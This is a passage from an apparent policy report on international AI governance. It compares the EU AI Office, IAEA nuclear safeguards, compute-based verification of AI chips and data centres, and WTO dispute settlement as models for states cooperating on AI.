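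Staffing also limits what a shared regulator can do. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement of the AI Act began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A report that Christoph cites recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the unit, but the companies it examines have far more engineers and know their own models better.

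### Why EU governments agreed

The EU based both the Act and its amendment mainly on Article 114 of one of its founding treaties, which allows common rules for the single market. Without such rules, a company might satisfy the French authorities and still have to change its product for Poland. No single country can veto a law made under Article 114, which can pass with the support of 55 percent of member states representing 65 percent of the EU's population.

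All 27 EU governments endorsed the AI Act in February 2024, but only after a dispute over the most powerful models. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued that developers of such models should follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. France and Germany each had a promising company to protect, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha respectively. The compromise kept binding rules but reserved the heaviest duties for the most advanced models. Most of the companies subject to those duties were American, which probably made the Act easier for European governments to accept.

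Many governments also lacked the means to do the job themselves. By March 2026, only eight had told the Commission their single contact point for national AI supervision, which was due the previous August. Germany wanted more time to set up its national supervisors, and Ireland asked the others to consider this, according to the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026). With an expert team in Brussels, each country didn't have to build its own.

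Experience with privacy law also supported central enforcement. The EU left enforcement of its 2016 privacy rules to national authorities, and Christoph notes that critics accused some of them of being inconsistent and having too few resources. A country that hosts a large technology company has a reason to go easy on it, as governments do with their polluters in Majone's example. Central enforcement makes it harder for one member to attract AI companies through leniency.

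These reasons were enough only because the EU's institutions already existed. The Commission had decades of experience fining companies under competition law. EU regulations apply directly in every member state, and companies can challenge the Commission's decisions before the EU's Court of Justice, so governments did not have to trust the AI Office alone. The single market gave foreign developers a strong reason to comply. A government that disliked the AI Act could not leave it without leaving the EU.

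A treaty from the same year shows what happens without such institutions. The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, has more members and is best known for its human rights court, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed it immediately. The convention creates no shared regulator, so each country supervises AI through its own authorities and reports to a conference of the members.

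### How far could this spread beyond Europe?

Governments could gain more from jointly penalizing lax rules than from sharing technical formats, which hardly needs an international authority. The EU can already pressure foreign developers alone, but most countries' markets are too small for that. Smaller countries might therefore gain most from joining a certification scheme, if enough large markets belonged to it.

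Other governments could check an auditor's findings about national regulators fairly well by examining the same laws, staffing and inspection records. They would find it much harder to tell whether the standards themselves prevented harm. Aviation investigators can usually establish why an aircraft crashed and change the rules accordingly. There are far fewer AI accidents to learn from, and developers may not disclose them.

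The two approaches differ most in how much secrecy states would give up. Countries that accepted audits of their regulators would reveal how they supervised AI, but they could still deny foreigners access to the models themselves. A regulator like the AI Office needs access to the models, perhaps including their source code. EU governments could grant the AI Office that power at little risk because few of them host frontier developers and the Act does not cover military or national security uses. The United States and China would expose some of their most valuable technology by granting similar access.

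Those two governments also do not seem to want the same rules. They might accept common definitions and reporting formats, and perhaps audits that check only whether each country has a regulator and whether it does what national law requires. Minimum safety rules that could delay a release would be much harder to agree on, and a shared regulator would be harder still. EU members could accept a shared regulator partly because they had spent decades settling similar disputes over other products.

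A country that cannot or will not follow an ICAO standard may notify ICAO of the difference, and other governments can then decide how to treat its airlines. A similar rule could make AI standards easier to accept, because a government could reject a particular safety test without leaving the agreement. Its developers might lose foreign customers as a result, but if they did not, the exemption would bring back regulatory arbitrage.

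## Would states let outside inspectors check their AI computing?

Auditors who examine only a country's AI regulator have to take much of its work on trust. Inspectors who could enter data centres, or read reliable records of how the chips inside had been used, could check for themselves whether developers were keeping to an agreement. The usual model is the IAEA, which checks that governments are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons.

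### How nuclear safeguards work

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. All other members promise not to build nuclear weapons and have to let the IAEA check their nuclear material. These checks, known as safeguards, work in six steps:

1. The government declares its nuclear material and gives the IAEA the designs of the plants that hold it.
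2. Plant operators keep accounts of all the material that enters and leaves, and regularly measure what they have.
3. The IAEA puts seals on containers and cameras in storage halls, so that it can tell whether anyone has moved something between visits. A seal cannot keep a container shut, but it shows if someone has opened it.
4. Inspectors visit and compare the accounts with what they can count, weigh and sample.
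5. If material is missing or a government won't explain something, the IAEA's Director General tells its Board of Governors, on which 35 countries sit. The Board can find the state in non-compliance by majority vote.
6. The Board can report the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The IAEA itself cannot force its way into a site.

The accounting in the second step is simple arithmetic. A plant that starts the year with 300 kilograms of plutonium, receives 100 and ships 90 should end the year with 310. If inspectors find only 302, either someone has taken 8 kilograms or the measurements were slightly wrong.

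The IAEA decides how much missing nuclear material matters by using the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. It also sets a target for how quickly inspectors should notice a loss.

| Material | Significant quantity | Target for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | One month, or three if it is still in spent fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month, if no reactor has used it |
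| Less enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

With these figures, inspectors have to find out within a month whether 25 kilograms of uranium-235 are missing, instead of guessing at a government's intentions. The same figures show how much a known stockpile matters. Before the bombing of its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities, which fits the IAEA's warning that it could be enough for ten bombs.

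The method is less precise at very large plants. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year from spent fuel. A measurement error of 1 percent there would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, so inspectors also have to rely on cameras and on being present while the plant runs.

### What the Additional Protocol added

Safeguards had a serious gap until the 1990s because inspectors mostly checked what governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site the IAEA visited regularly.

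The IAEA's Board responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a separate agreement that each state can choose to accept. A state that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, nuclear research and production of equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of nuclear material. This lets them look for activities the government has not declared.

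About 140 states have brought the protocol into force. Most of them had nothing to hide and wanted their neighbours inspected in the same way. The protocol also lets a government shield commercial and military secrets during a visit, and the IAEA can carry out fewer routine inspections in states with a clean record. The five nuclear powers accepted versions of their own, which helped countries such as Germany and Japan, whose nuclear industries did not want to bear the burden alone. Brazil has long refused the protocol and has kept inspectors from seeing its centrifuges in full, saying it wants to protect the design.

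### The breakdown in Iran

Iran applied the protocol voluntarily for two periods and stopped in 2021. By then, inspectors had found uranium particles at places Iran had never declared. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran gave no technically credible explanation for them, and on 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States joined in, and the IAEA stopped its inspections.

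By November 2025 inspectors were back at many of the undamaged sites, according to the IAEA (2025). That month its Board passed a resolution urging Iran to cooperate fully. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Iran reacted by cancelling an agreement on how inspections of the bombed sites would resume. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026.

The IAEA Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, fifteen months after finding it in non-compliance. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) gives the vote as 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against. The previous referral, in 2006, led to several rounds of sanctions. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), action is unlikely this time because Russia and China can veto it.

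In November 2026 inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites. In the previous quarter they had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). The IAEA should check highly enriched uranium every month, so it has missed about 17 checks of Iran's stockpile. It also does not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing started.

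Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while the United States threatens to attack. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Iran also worries about confidentiality, because the United States has offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. The IAEA's measurements had worked well. It knew the size of the stockpile to a tenth of a kilogram and knew at once that it had lost track of it, but it had no way to get its inspectors back in.

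### The chemical inspections nobody has requested

On paper, the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes further than the nuclear rules. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The 41-member Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The accused government may cover equipment and papers unrelated to chemical weapons.

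In almost thirty years no member has requested such an inspection, although several have accused others of cheating. A government that names a site may reveal how its spies learned about it. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim to have been cleared, and it may demand an inspection in return. The right to request an inspection may also be weaker than it looks, because a 1998 American law lets the president refuse one on national security grounds, which the convention does not allow.

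Meanwhile, the same organisation has made thousands of routine visits to chemical plants and watched its members destroy all the stockpiles they had declared. Governments seem much more willing to use scheduled inspections than ones that begin with an accusation. An AI agreement would probably work better if inspectors chose data centres by a fixed rule or at random than if they waited for one government to accuse another.

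### When an inspection reveals too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states rarely agree to limit their weapons because inspectors would learn more than they need to verify compliance. For example, a visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles also shows how to attack the base. The usual explanation, fear of cheating, is incomplete in their view because a state that wants others to believe it is complying can let them inspect.

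A workable agreement therefore has to meet two conditions. Inspections must detect cheating often enough to deter it, and they must not reveal so much that the other side would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. Coe and Vaynman show in a formal model that if only the first condition applied, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because states could allow more inspection until it deterred cheating.

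An example with invented numbers shows how the two conditions can conflict. Suppose a state would gain 30 by secretly breaking an agreement and lose 50 if inspectors caught it. Inspections will deter it only if the chance of detection is above 60%. If assurance that its rival is complying is worth 20 to the state, it will consent to inspections only if the damage from exposed secrets is less than 20. The conditions conflict if inspections thorough enough to deter cheating would do more damage than that.

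| Type of inspection | Chance of detection | Expected penalty (must exceed 30) | Damage from exposed secrets (must be below 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and published reports | 30% | 15 | 2 |
| Scheduled visits to declared sites | 50% | 25 | 12 |
| Access to any site at any time | 80% | 40 | 35 |

Access to any site would deter cheating, since 40 is more than 30, but the state would refuse it because the damage of 35 outweighs its gain of 20. The state would accept either of the milder methods, but neither would deter cheating. So no agreement is possible, even though both sides would be better off with one.

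Iraq's experience with UN inspectors after 1991 fits this pattern. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that handled both weapons secrets and his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had reportedly used inspection visits to contact plotters. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he was hiding weapons. Iran's complaints about confidentiality raise the same difficulty, because it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a state that turns inspectors away is protecting itself or hiding a violation.

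Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count without inspections because the ships took years to build in open dockyards. They failed to limit armies and aircraft. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have shown how low its military stocks had fallen.

The best example of a solution is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept them either. The two sides settled on narrower inspections, which included a sensor at a missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. In the worked example, a device that caught cheating 70 percent of the time and did damage of only 10 would meet both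 conditions.

Politics also helped, because Soviet leaders had come to suspect that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide incompetence. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that domestic changes, such as a new leader, can lead rivals who expect deception to risk an agreement with intensive verification.

Coe and Vaynman chose their cases partly because the cases differ so much in period and type of weapon, which makes the common pattern more convincing. The arms races they cover account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. The governments involved also had deep political conflicts, so the trade-off may not have caused all of that arming.

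Their theory also gives states a reason to use an international inspectorate instead of inspecting one another. A neutral body could see everything and report only whether a state had complied. But both sides would have to trust it to keep the rest secret, and the CIA's use of the UN inspections in Iraq makes that trust harder to establish.

### What inspectors could count in AI

An AI agreement would need to cover things that states can declare and inspectors can count, as nuclear agreements cover plutonium and uranium. The best candidates are advanced chips, the data centres that hold them, and the largest training runs, in which developers use thousands of chips for months to produce a new model. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that compute is easier to detect, withhold and measure than data or algorithms.

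The counterpart of the significant quantity would be a compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) defines it as the amount above which a violation becomes possible, so inspectors have to verify all compute beyond it. A common threshold in recent regulation is 10²⁶ operations for one training run. Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022, can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If a developer gets 40 percent of that in practice, one chip performs about 3 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so the run needs about 32,000 chips for three months, a number that would be hard to overlook. With the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵, the number falls to about 3,200.

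Inspectors would need evidence of how chips had been used, as well as a count of them, because the same chips can train a banned model one month and answer customers' questions the next. Uranium enriched to 60 percent is suspicious wherever inspectors find it, but a rack of chips looks the same whatever it is computing.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) predicts that arms control will be hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses are difficult to tell apart and it is common in both the economy and the armed forces. Both conditions increasingly apply to AI. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, inspectors have to look closely to detect cheating, in places where companies and perhaps armies keep other secrets.

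### What verification tools can do in 2026

Ansari reviewed 20 proposed ways to monitor or control AI hardware and rated how close each was to working. Five of them show the range of ratings.

| Tool | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and technical records | How many chips a customer used, and for how long | Usable now |
| Power monitoring | Whether a site is using as much electricity as a large AI cluster | Usable now for rough detection |
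| Software that classifies computing jobs | Whether a job looks like AI training | Usable now if the operator cooperates |
| Identity checks on customers | Who is renting large amounts of compute | Near-term |
| Meters built into chips | How many operations each chip has performed | Needs research and development |

The tools that work today are useful to a regulator dealing with cooperative companies. Billing records cover only the provider that keeps them. Power monitoring cannot distinguish AI training from a large climate simulation, and Ansari found no published estimate of how often it would raise a false alarm.

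Classification software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy in tests, but most of the jobs it flags could still be false alarms if few jobs are AI training. Suppose a cloud company runs 1,000 jobs, 20 of them AI training, and the software correctly classifies 95 percent of each kind. It would flag 19 of the training jobs and 49 of the others. More than two-thirds of the flags would be false, so inspectors would have to look further into dozens of customers' jobs that involved no AI training. Nobody has systematically tested how well the software performs when an operator tries to mislead it.

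Ansari's main finding is that the tools a treaty would need most are the least mature. Meters inside chips could give rivals a record that neither had to take on trust, but no working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them, followed by four years for enough of the chips to come into use. If governments had started in 2026, the system would have been ready between about 2032 and 2034. By then more countries may be making advanced chips, which would make it harder to get every manufacturer to include a meter.

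Some researchers are working on methods that do not need new chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster of AI chips, using equipment that does not require the two sides to trust the same processor. Like footage from the IAEA's cameras, the recordings would be raw evidence of how the operator had used the compute, and someone would still have to analyse them.

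None of these methods detects undeclared chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* excludes undeclared compute from its scope, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that checks on chip use can cover only chips that inspectors already monitor. An AI inspectorate that started today would have the same weakness as IAEA safeguards in Iraq before 1991. It could partly compensate with sales records, satellite images and whistleblowers, much as the IAEA now combines declarations with other information.

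An inspectorate might not need perfect tools, though. Ansari argues that its equipment should be required to reveal tampering, as an IAEA seal does, rather than to be impossible to defeat. A broken seal gives inspectors enough reason to start asking questions.

### Where the nuclear comparison weakens

The amount of uranium needed for a bomb has hardly changed since the IAEA set its significant quantities, but the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, the number of chips needed would fall from the 32,000 in the earlier calculation to 4,000 within two years and 500 within four. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the threshold and visiting more sites, most of which would be doing ordinary business.

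Inspections could still be useful at the frontier, because developers have used efficiency gains to train more capable models and the largest training runs have kept growing. An inspectorate could realistically hope to learn who was training the most powerful models, but it could not prevent others from matching those models a few years later.

Inspectors also cannot account for trained models the way they can for plutonium or chips. If 8 kilograms of plutonium leave a plant, the plant has 8 kilograms less, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing. Once a developer has released a model for anyone to download, no inspector can keep track of the copies.

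Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that apply nuclear lessons to AI. Critics of the comparison also raise broader objections, commonly that AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, experts disagree about its dangers, and it changes quickly and unpredictably. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful despite these differences, because researchers can also learn from nuclear policies that would fail for AI. Her example is the American plan of 1946 to put dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as a way to preserve the American lead, and an AI plan that froze one country's advantage would probably meet the same response.

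The non-proliferation treaty requires inspections only of states that have given up nuclear weapons. Under separate agreements, the five nuclear powers choose which civilian sites to open to inspectors and can later withdraw them. If AI inspections followed this model closely, inspectors would have full rights in countries that had no frontier models and very few in the United States and China. The 1987 missile treaty is a better precedent for those two countries, because the United States and the Soviet Union both accepted inspections of their own weapons.

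### Belfield's proposal for an agency

Belfield (2024) sets out the fullest plan for an AI equivalent of the IAEA in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. His International AI Agency would develop safety standards, monitor whether countries and companies followed them, and help more countries benefit from AI. The last task is modelled on the IAEA's mandate to promote nuclear energy as well as police it, and would give countries without frontier developers a reason to join.

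The agency would grow in five phases:

1. National AI safety institutes test frontier models.
2. The institutes set up ways to share data and do research together.
3. Governments agree on common safeguards at AI summits.
4. The agency begins to monitor compliance, first by comparing what companies publish with what they promised, then by trying out remote checks that use cryptography.
5. Auditors visit frontier data centres, for example to confirm that nobody has tampered with monitoring features on the chips.

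Belfield would back the agency with a separate agreement under which only countries that met its standards could import the most advanced chips. His agency would examine companies and their data centres directly, whereas the organisation that Trager and colleagues propose would certify national regulators. Belfield regards this as a difference of degree, since both bodies could do some direct inspection and some certification.

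He answers three criticisms of the comparison with the IAEA. One is that governments do not agree on how dangerous AI is, and he replies that testing will produce the evidence. That now looks optimistic, because governments have since done a good deal of testing without agreeing on what to do. Another is that AI is intangible. He replies that a trained model may be, but training one takes an enormous amount of equipment. Many steps in making advanced chips involve only one to three companies, while each of the controlled goods used in nuclear programmes has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. This is his strongest argument, though it applies to training, not to copies of the finished model.

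Finally, although some critics say the IAEA has failed, Belfield points out that most assessments consider it very successful at building agreement on safeguards and detecting violations. He wrote before inspections collapsed in Iran. That case supports him on detection, but it weakens the idea that detection reliably leads to a response.

The plan also assumes that progress in AI will continue to depend on ever more compute. Belfield expected that by 2030 a training run could use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and as much power as a city of a million people. He accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms or other advances made such large concentrations of compute unnecessary. Some of the national rules he hoped to build on are no longer in force. The United States revoked its order on reporting large training runs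 in January 2025. Ansari notes that neither the EU nor the United Kingdom has an independent technical way to check the compute figures that developers report.

### Which inspections could states accept?

Outside inspection could bring a larger gain than any of the milder functions. If the United States and China agreed to limit certain training runs, neither could prove on its own that it was complying. They could inspect each other directly, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to do in 1987, without delegating any authority. An international inspectorate would be more useful if it could report only the result and not what it saw, or if other countries wanted the same assurance.

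Members could check part of the inspectors' work. A second team can recount the chips in a data centre, and experts from several countries can examine the same records. But inspectors may find no undeclared data centres because there are none, or because they looked in the wrong places. The IAEA had no reason to doubt its reports on Iraq until after the war.

How much secrecy states would give up depends mostly on what inspectors examine. A large data centre's location and power use are already hard to hide, so letting inspectors count its chips would reveal fairly little. But records of what the chips computed could reveal commercial methods, customers' data and military work. Governments would almost certainly exclude military data centres, which would leave rivals wondering what was happening in them.

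The key states would also have to want the same limit on AI training. Nuclear inspections followed a bargain in which most states had already decided they were safer if no other state got nuclear weapons. At present, the United States and China have no limit on AI training that inspectors could verify. Most of the technical research doesn't address whether states would want one. *How to Catch a GPU*, for example, assesses feasibility without considering law, business interests or sovereignty.

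A government could always expel the inspectors, as Iran has in effect done at its bombed sites, but the expulsion would at least warn other states. Since a large training run takes months, they would have some time to respond before the model was finished, provided they had agreed beforehand what to do.

On this evidence, states might accept a register of advanced chips and scheduled chip counts at declared civilian data centres. They could later agree to provide records of chip use if engineers can build tools that confirm a limit without exposing the work, as the sensor at the missile factory did. The countries where a right to search any site at any time matters most would probably reject it. In the meantime, the United States and China could each offer one ordinary commercial data centre where their experts and a few neutral ones could test which tools work and how much information they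 reveal.

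## Would states let an international court settle AI disputes?

Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but governments may still disagree about whether their agreement allowed that many. They can argue until one gives up, or ask a court or panel to decide. A government that chooses a court has to accept that it may lose, yet states have created dozens of international courts.

### Why governments create courts that may rule against them

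One reason for states to use a tribunal is that negotiators cannot foresee every case. Posner and Yoo (2005), in *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals*, give the example of the Rio Grande border between the United States and Mexico. Under the two countries' treaties, the border moved if the river shifted gradually but stayed put if it jumped to a new channel. After a flood in 1864, nobody could establish how much of the river's movement had been gradual, and both countries claimed the Chamizal Tract, the land between the old and new channels. Each side's experts were likely to favour their own government, and each government could hide records that helped the other. A neutral tribunal can demand the records, hear both sides and give one answer.

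An AI treaty would leave similar gaps. For example, a limit on the size of training runs might not specify whether two runs that share intermediate results count as one.

The threat of retaliation by the other side gives a state a reason to keep a treaty, and the same reason to accept a neutral tribunal's ruling against it. That threat is not always enough. In 1911, arbitrators divided the Chamizal Tract between the United States and Mexico, but the United States rejected the ruling, and the two governments did not settle the dispute until 1963.

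Governments also use courts to hold one another to their promises, and accept losing some cases because they expect to win others. They can cite a ruling to justify an unpopular policy at home, as the Italian government did with IMF demands. In trade cases, rulings that accept part of the losing government's argument make compliance more likely when a legislature has to change the law, but seem to make no difference when the executive can act alone.

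### Do judges need to be independent?

Posner and Yoo call a tribunal "dependent" if the states in a dispute appoint its judges for that dispute. Independent judges have fixed terms, and states cannot refuse their jurisdiction when they expect a case to go badly. Posner and Yoo think independence makes international courts less effective, though most international lawyers regard it as a strength. In their view, states comply with rulings that reflect their shared interests, but independent judges may follow moral ideals or favour outsiders instead. Independence works inside a country because the government enforces judgments and the legislature can change a law that judges have misread, but international courts have no such government or legislature to support them.

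Posner and Yoo compared the records of six systems, including the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the WTO and the two main European courts, and found that greater independence did not improve performance. The European courts are independent and successful, but Posner and Yoo attribute their success to Europe's unusual political and economic unity.

Helfer and Slaughter (2005), in *Why States Create International Tribunals*, reply that Posner and Yoo's argument conflicts with their own table. The two European courts and the WTO's Appellate Body scored highest for both independence and effectiveness. The comparison also relied heavily on courts where only states can sue, although courts that hear private parties are often more effective because they have allies in domestic politics. Governments also kept creating independent courts and bringing them more cases.

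Helfer and Slaughter argue that states can choose only between courts that depend on them completely and courts with "constrained independence". Governments write the rules and select the judges, who also care about their professional reputations and know that states can ignore their rulings. Within those limits, an independent court makes states' promises more credible because it is more likely to identify and declare violations.

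The Iran–United States claims tribunal shows why simply dividing courts into dependent and independent ones is unhelpful. Posner and Yoo class it as dependent because of how its judges were chosen, yet its advance funding limited both governments' control. The statistics cannot settle the argument either, because states decide which disputes each kind of court hears. A dependent tribunal may have a good record partly because governments gave it disputes they already wanted to end.

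The political scientist Karen Alter goes further than Helfer and Slaughter in *Agents or Trustees?* (2008). She argues that governments choose international judges for their professional standing and expect them to use their own judgement, so threats not to reappoint them have little influence. In her view, a government that dislikes a ruling has to persuade others that the ruling is legally wrong. Events at the WTO have since severely tested all three views.

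### How the WTO settles a dispute

The WTO's *A unique contribution* describes trade disputes as essentially about "broken promises". The WTO's procedure for settling them has five stages. Most of the deadlines below come from Beijing Review's *WTO Dispute Settlement Process* (2013).

1. The complaining government asks the other for consultations. If they have not settled within 60 days, it can request a panel.
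2. The other government can block the first request but not the second. The panel, usually three trade experts, should report within six months, or three in urgent cases.
3. The Dispute Settlement Body, on which all members sit, adopts the report 20 to 60 days after members receive it, unless every member objects. Adoption is practically automatic, because the winner would have to object to its own victory. Before 1995 the loser could block a ruling.
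4. Either side can appeal on points of law before adoption. Three of the Appellate Body's seven members hear the case and have at most 90 days to decide it. Members then have to accept the result unless they all object.
5. The loser gets a reasonable time to comply, normally up to 15 months. If it doesn't, the winner can ask permission to retaliate, usually with tariffs that cost the loser no more trade than the violation costs the winner.

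States used this system heavily. According to WITA (2026), an American association of trade professionals, they requested consultations 631 times between 1995 and 2024. Panels issued 297 reports, and the parties appealed 195 of them. The ICJ opened only 201 cases between 1947 and September 2025, although it can hear almost any kind of legal dispute.

Many estimates put eventual compliance with WTO rulings at 80 percent or more. Peritz, who keeps a database of how governments responded after losing, concludes in *Book and WTO Dispute Data* that international economic courts promote cooperation. But governments mostly bring cases that they expect to win and consider worth the legal costs, so the compliance rate is little evidence about violations that never reached a panel. Compliance also takes longer when the dispute is about something other than tariffs, as most AI disputes would be.

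Another weakness is that the winner of a WTO case gets no compensation for the period before the compliance deadline. President George W. Bush imposed tariffs on steel in March 2002, lost at the WTO, and lifted them in December 2003, just before other countries could retaliate. American steelmakers had 21 months of illegal protection without legal penalty. Even if everyone meets the deadlines, a case with an appeal takes about 15 months, and compliance can take another 15. By then, developers would probably have replaced the AI model in dispute.

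### How the United States disabled the Appellate Body

It is almost impossible for WTO members to block a ruling, but any one of them can block the appointment of a judge to the Appellate Body, because appointments require consensus. The Obama administration blocked the reappointment of a South Korean judge in 2016, and the Trump administration then blocked every appointment. In December 2019 the Appellate Body fell below the three members it needs to hear an appeal, and the last member left in November 2020.

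The WTO's panels still hear disputes, but a government that loses can now "appeal into the void", to a body with no judges. Members cannot adopt the panel's report while the appeal is pending, so losing governments have in effect regained the veto they once had. WITA counts 59 disputes since late 2020, of which 31 ended in such appeals.

The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) made its legal case in its *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020). Its main complaints about procedure were that the judges:

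- missed the 90-day deadline for appeals;
- went on hearing cases after their terms had ended;
- reviewed facts, including the meaning of a country's own laws, when members had authorised them to review only legal questions;
- gave opinions on matters they did not need to decide;
- expected panels to treat earlier rulings as binding precedent.

USTR also accused the judges of inventing obligations, some of which made it harder to act against subsidies from Chinese state-owned companies. It objected on democratic grounds to three people in Geneva imposing rules that Congress had never approved.

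Some of these complaints have merit, since the treaty sets a 90-day limit and the judges often exceeded it. The evidence of bias against the United States is weaker. Kucik's *Understanding the Crisis in Geneva* found that the United States lost 89 percent of its disputes, compared with an average of 92 percent for all members. It faced far more cases than any other member, 154 by Kucik's count, which may explain why it felt singled out. Kucik also found that the Appellate Body followed its own precedents 77 percent of the time and extended them 10 percent of the time, so the charge that judges were making law has some basis. But precedent also helped make the system useful. *Litigating Rivalry* (Comerma 2026) cites research showing that earlier rulings make early settlement more likely, because both sides can better predict who would win.

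Alter's theory holds only partly here. The United States could close the court by blocking appointments, but blocking them did not make the judges adopt the American view. USTR complained that the judges had recently repeated their disputed reading of the subsidy rules.

### The interim arrangement and the position in 2026

In April 2020 a group of WTO members created a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). They promised to take appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitration under an existing WTO rule and to accept the result. Arbitrators are drawn at random from a standing pool of ten, so the parties cannot choose them. When Cambodia joined in September 2026, the arrangement reached 62 members with 60.4 percent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). China, the EU, Japan and the United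 Kingdom are members, but the United States is not.

Members of the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, which hears appeals in some WTO disputes, have used it only twice for a full appeal, though its existence may have encouraged others to settle. The first case was about Colombian duties on frozen fries. In the second, in July 2025, arbitrators ruled for the EU against China over Chinese court orders that stopped owners of telecoms patents from suing abroad. By joining the arrangement, China had agreed in advance to let outsiders rule on a dispute about advanced technology.

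Posner and Yoo could fairly cite the Appellate Body's collapse as proof that independent courts provoke the states they depend on. But when the other governments were free to design a replacement, they again chose a system in which the parties do not select the arbitrators. It seems that many states want independent judges, and that one powerful state can prevent them from having a court that covers all states.

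Nothing suggests that the WTO's Appellate Body will be restored soon. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect it to remain inactive for years and think many proposed reforms would weaken appeals. Trade β Blog, in its *TIMELINE* (2026), had found no reported progress on dispute settlement since December 2024. On 24 November 2026, 132 members proposed filling the vacancies for the 102nd time, and the United States refused again, citing 56 examples of overreach, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

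At the same meeting, Brazil asked for a panel on new American tariffs. MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026) records that governments launched 13 disputes in 2025, up from 10 the year before. Comerma argues that great powers now use litigation partly as a bargaining tool, which would explain why they keep suing even though the loser can escape a final ruling.

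### Four conditions for accepting a court

The trade record suggests four conditions under which governments will accept a court and go on accepting it.

For states to accept an international court for AI disputes, each needs to expect to be the complainant in some cases and the accused in others. The rules should be fairly precise, because a court that has to fill large gaps will look as if it is making law. It also helps if the remedy is limited. After the EU lost the case over beef hormones, it kept its ban and accepted American tariffs on about $117 million of its exports a year. Because the EU could tolerate that outcome, it had no need to attack the court.

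The remaining condition is that the parties expect to go on dealing with one another. Suppose that complying with a ruling costs a government *K* once, and that the other members' compliance is worth *B* to it in every later year. If it values each year at a fraction *δ* of the one before, it should comply when

*K* < *δB* / (1 − *δ*).

With *B* = 5 and *δ* = 0.8, a state should accept any ruling under which it loses less than 20. With *δ* = 0.5, the limit falls to 5. A government would have a low *δ* if it expected a decisive lead in AI to end its need for its rivals' cooperation, and it would then have little reason to obey a court that slowed it down.

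### Three possible AI disputes

Suppose a country requires expensive safety tests for large models, and another complains that the real aim is to protect local developers. The WTO could hear this case. Its agreement on technical barriers to trade lets governments regulate products for safety, but not in ways that discriminate against imports or restrict trade more than necessary. If customers use the model as an online service, a different agreement applies, and the outcome depends partly on which services the country has promised to open to foreign suppliers. In either case, the accused government could invoke national security, and the United States maintains that no panel may review such a claim.

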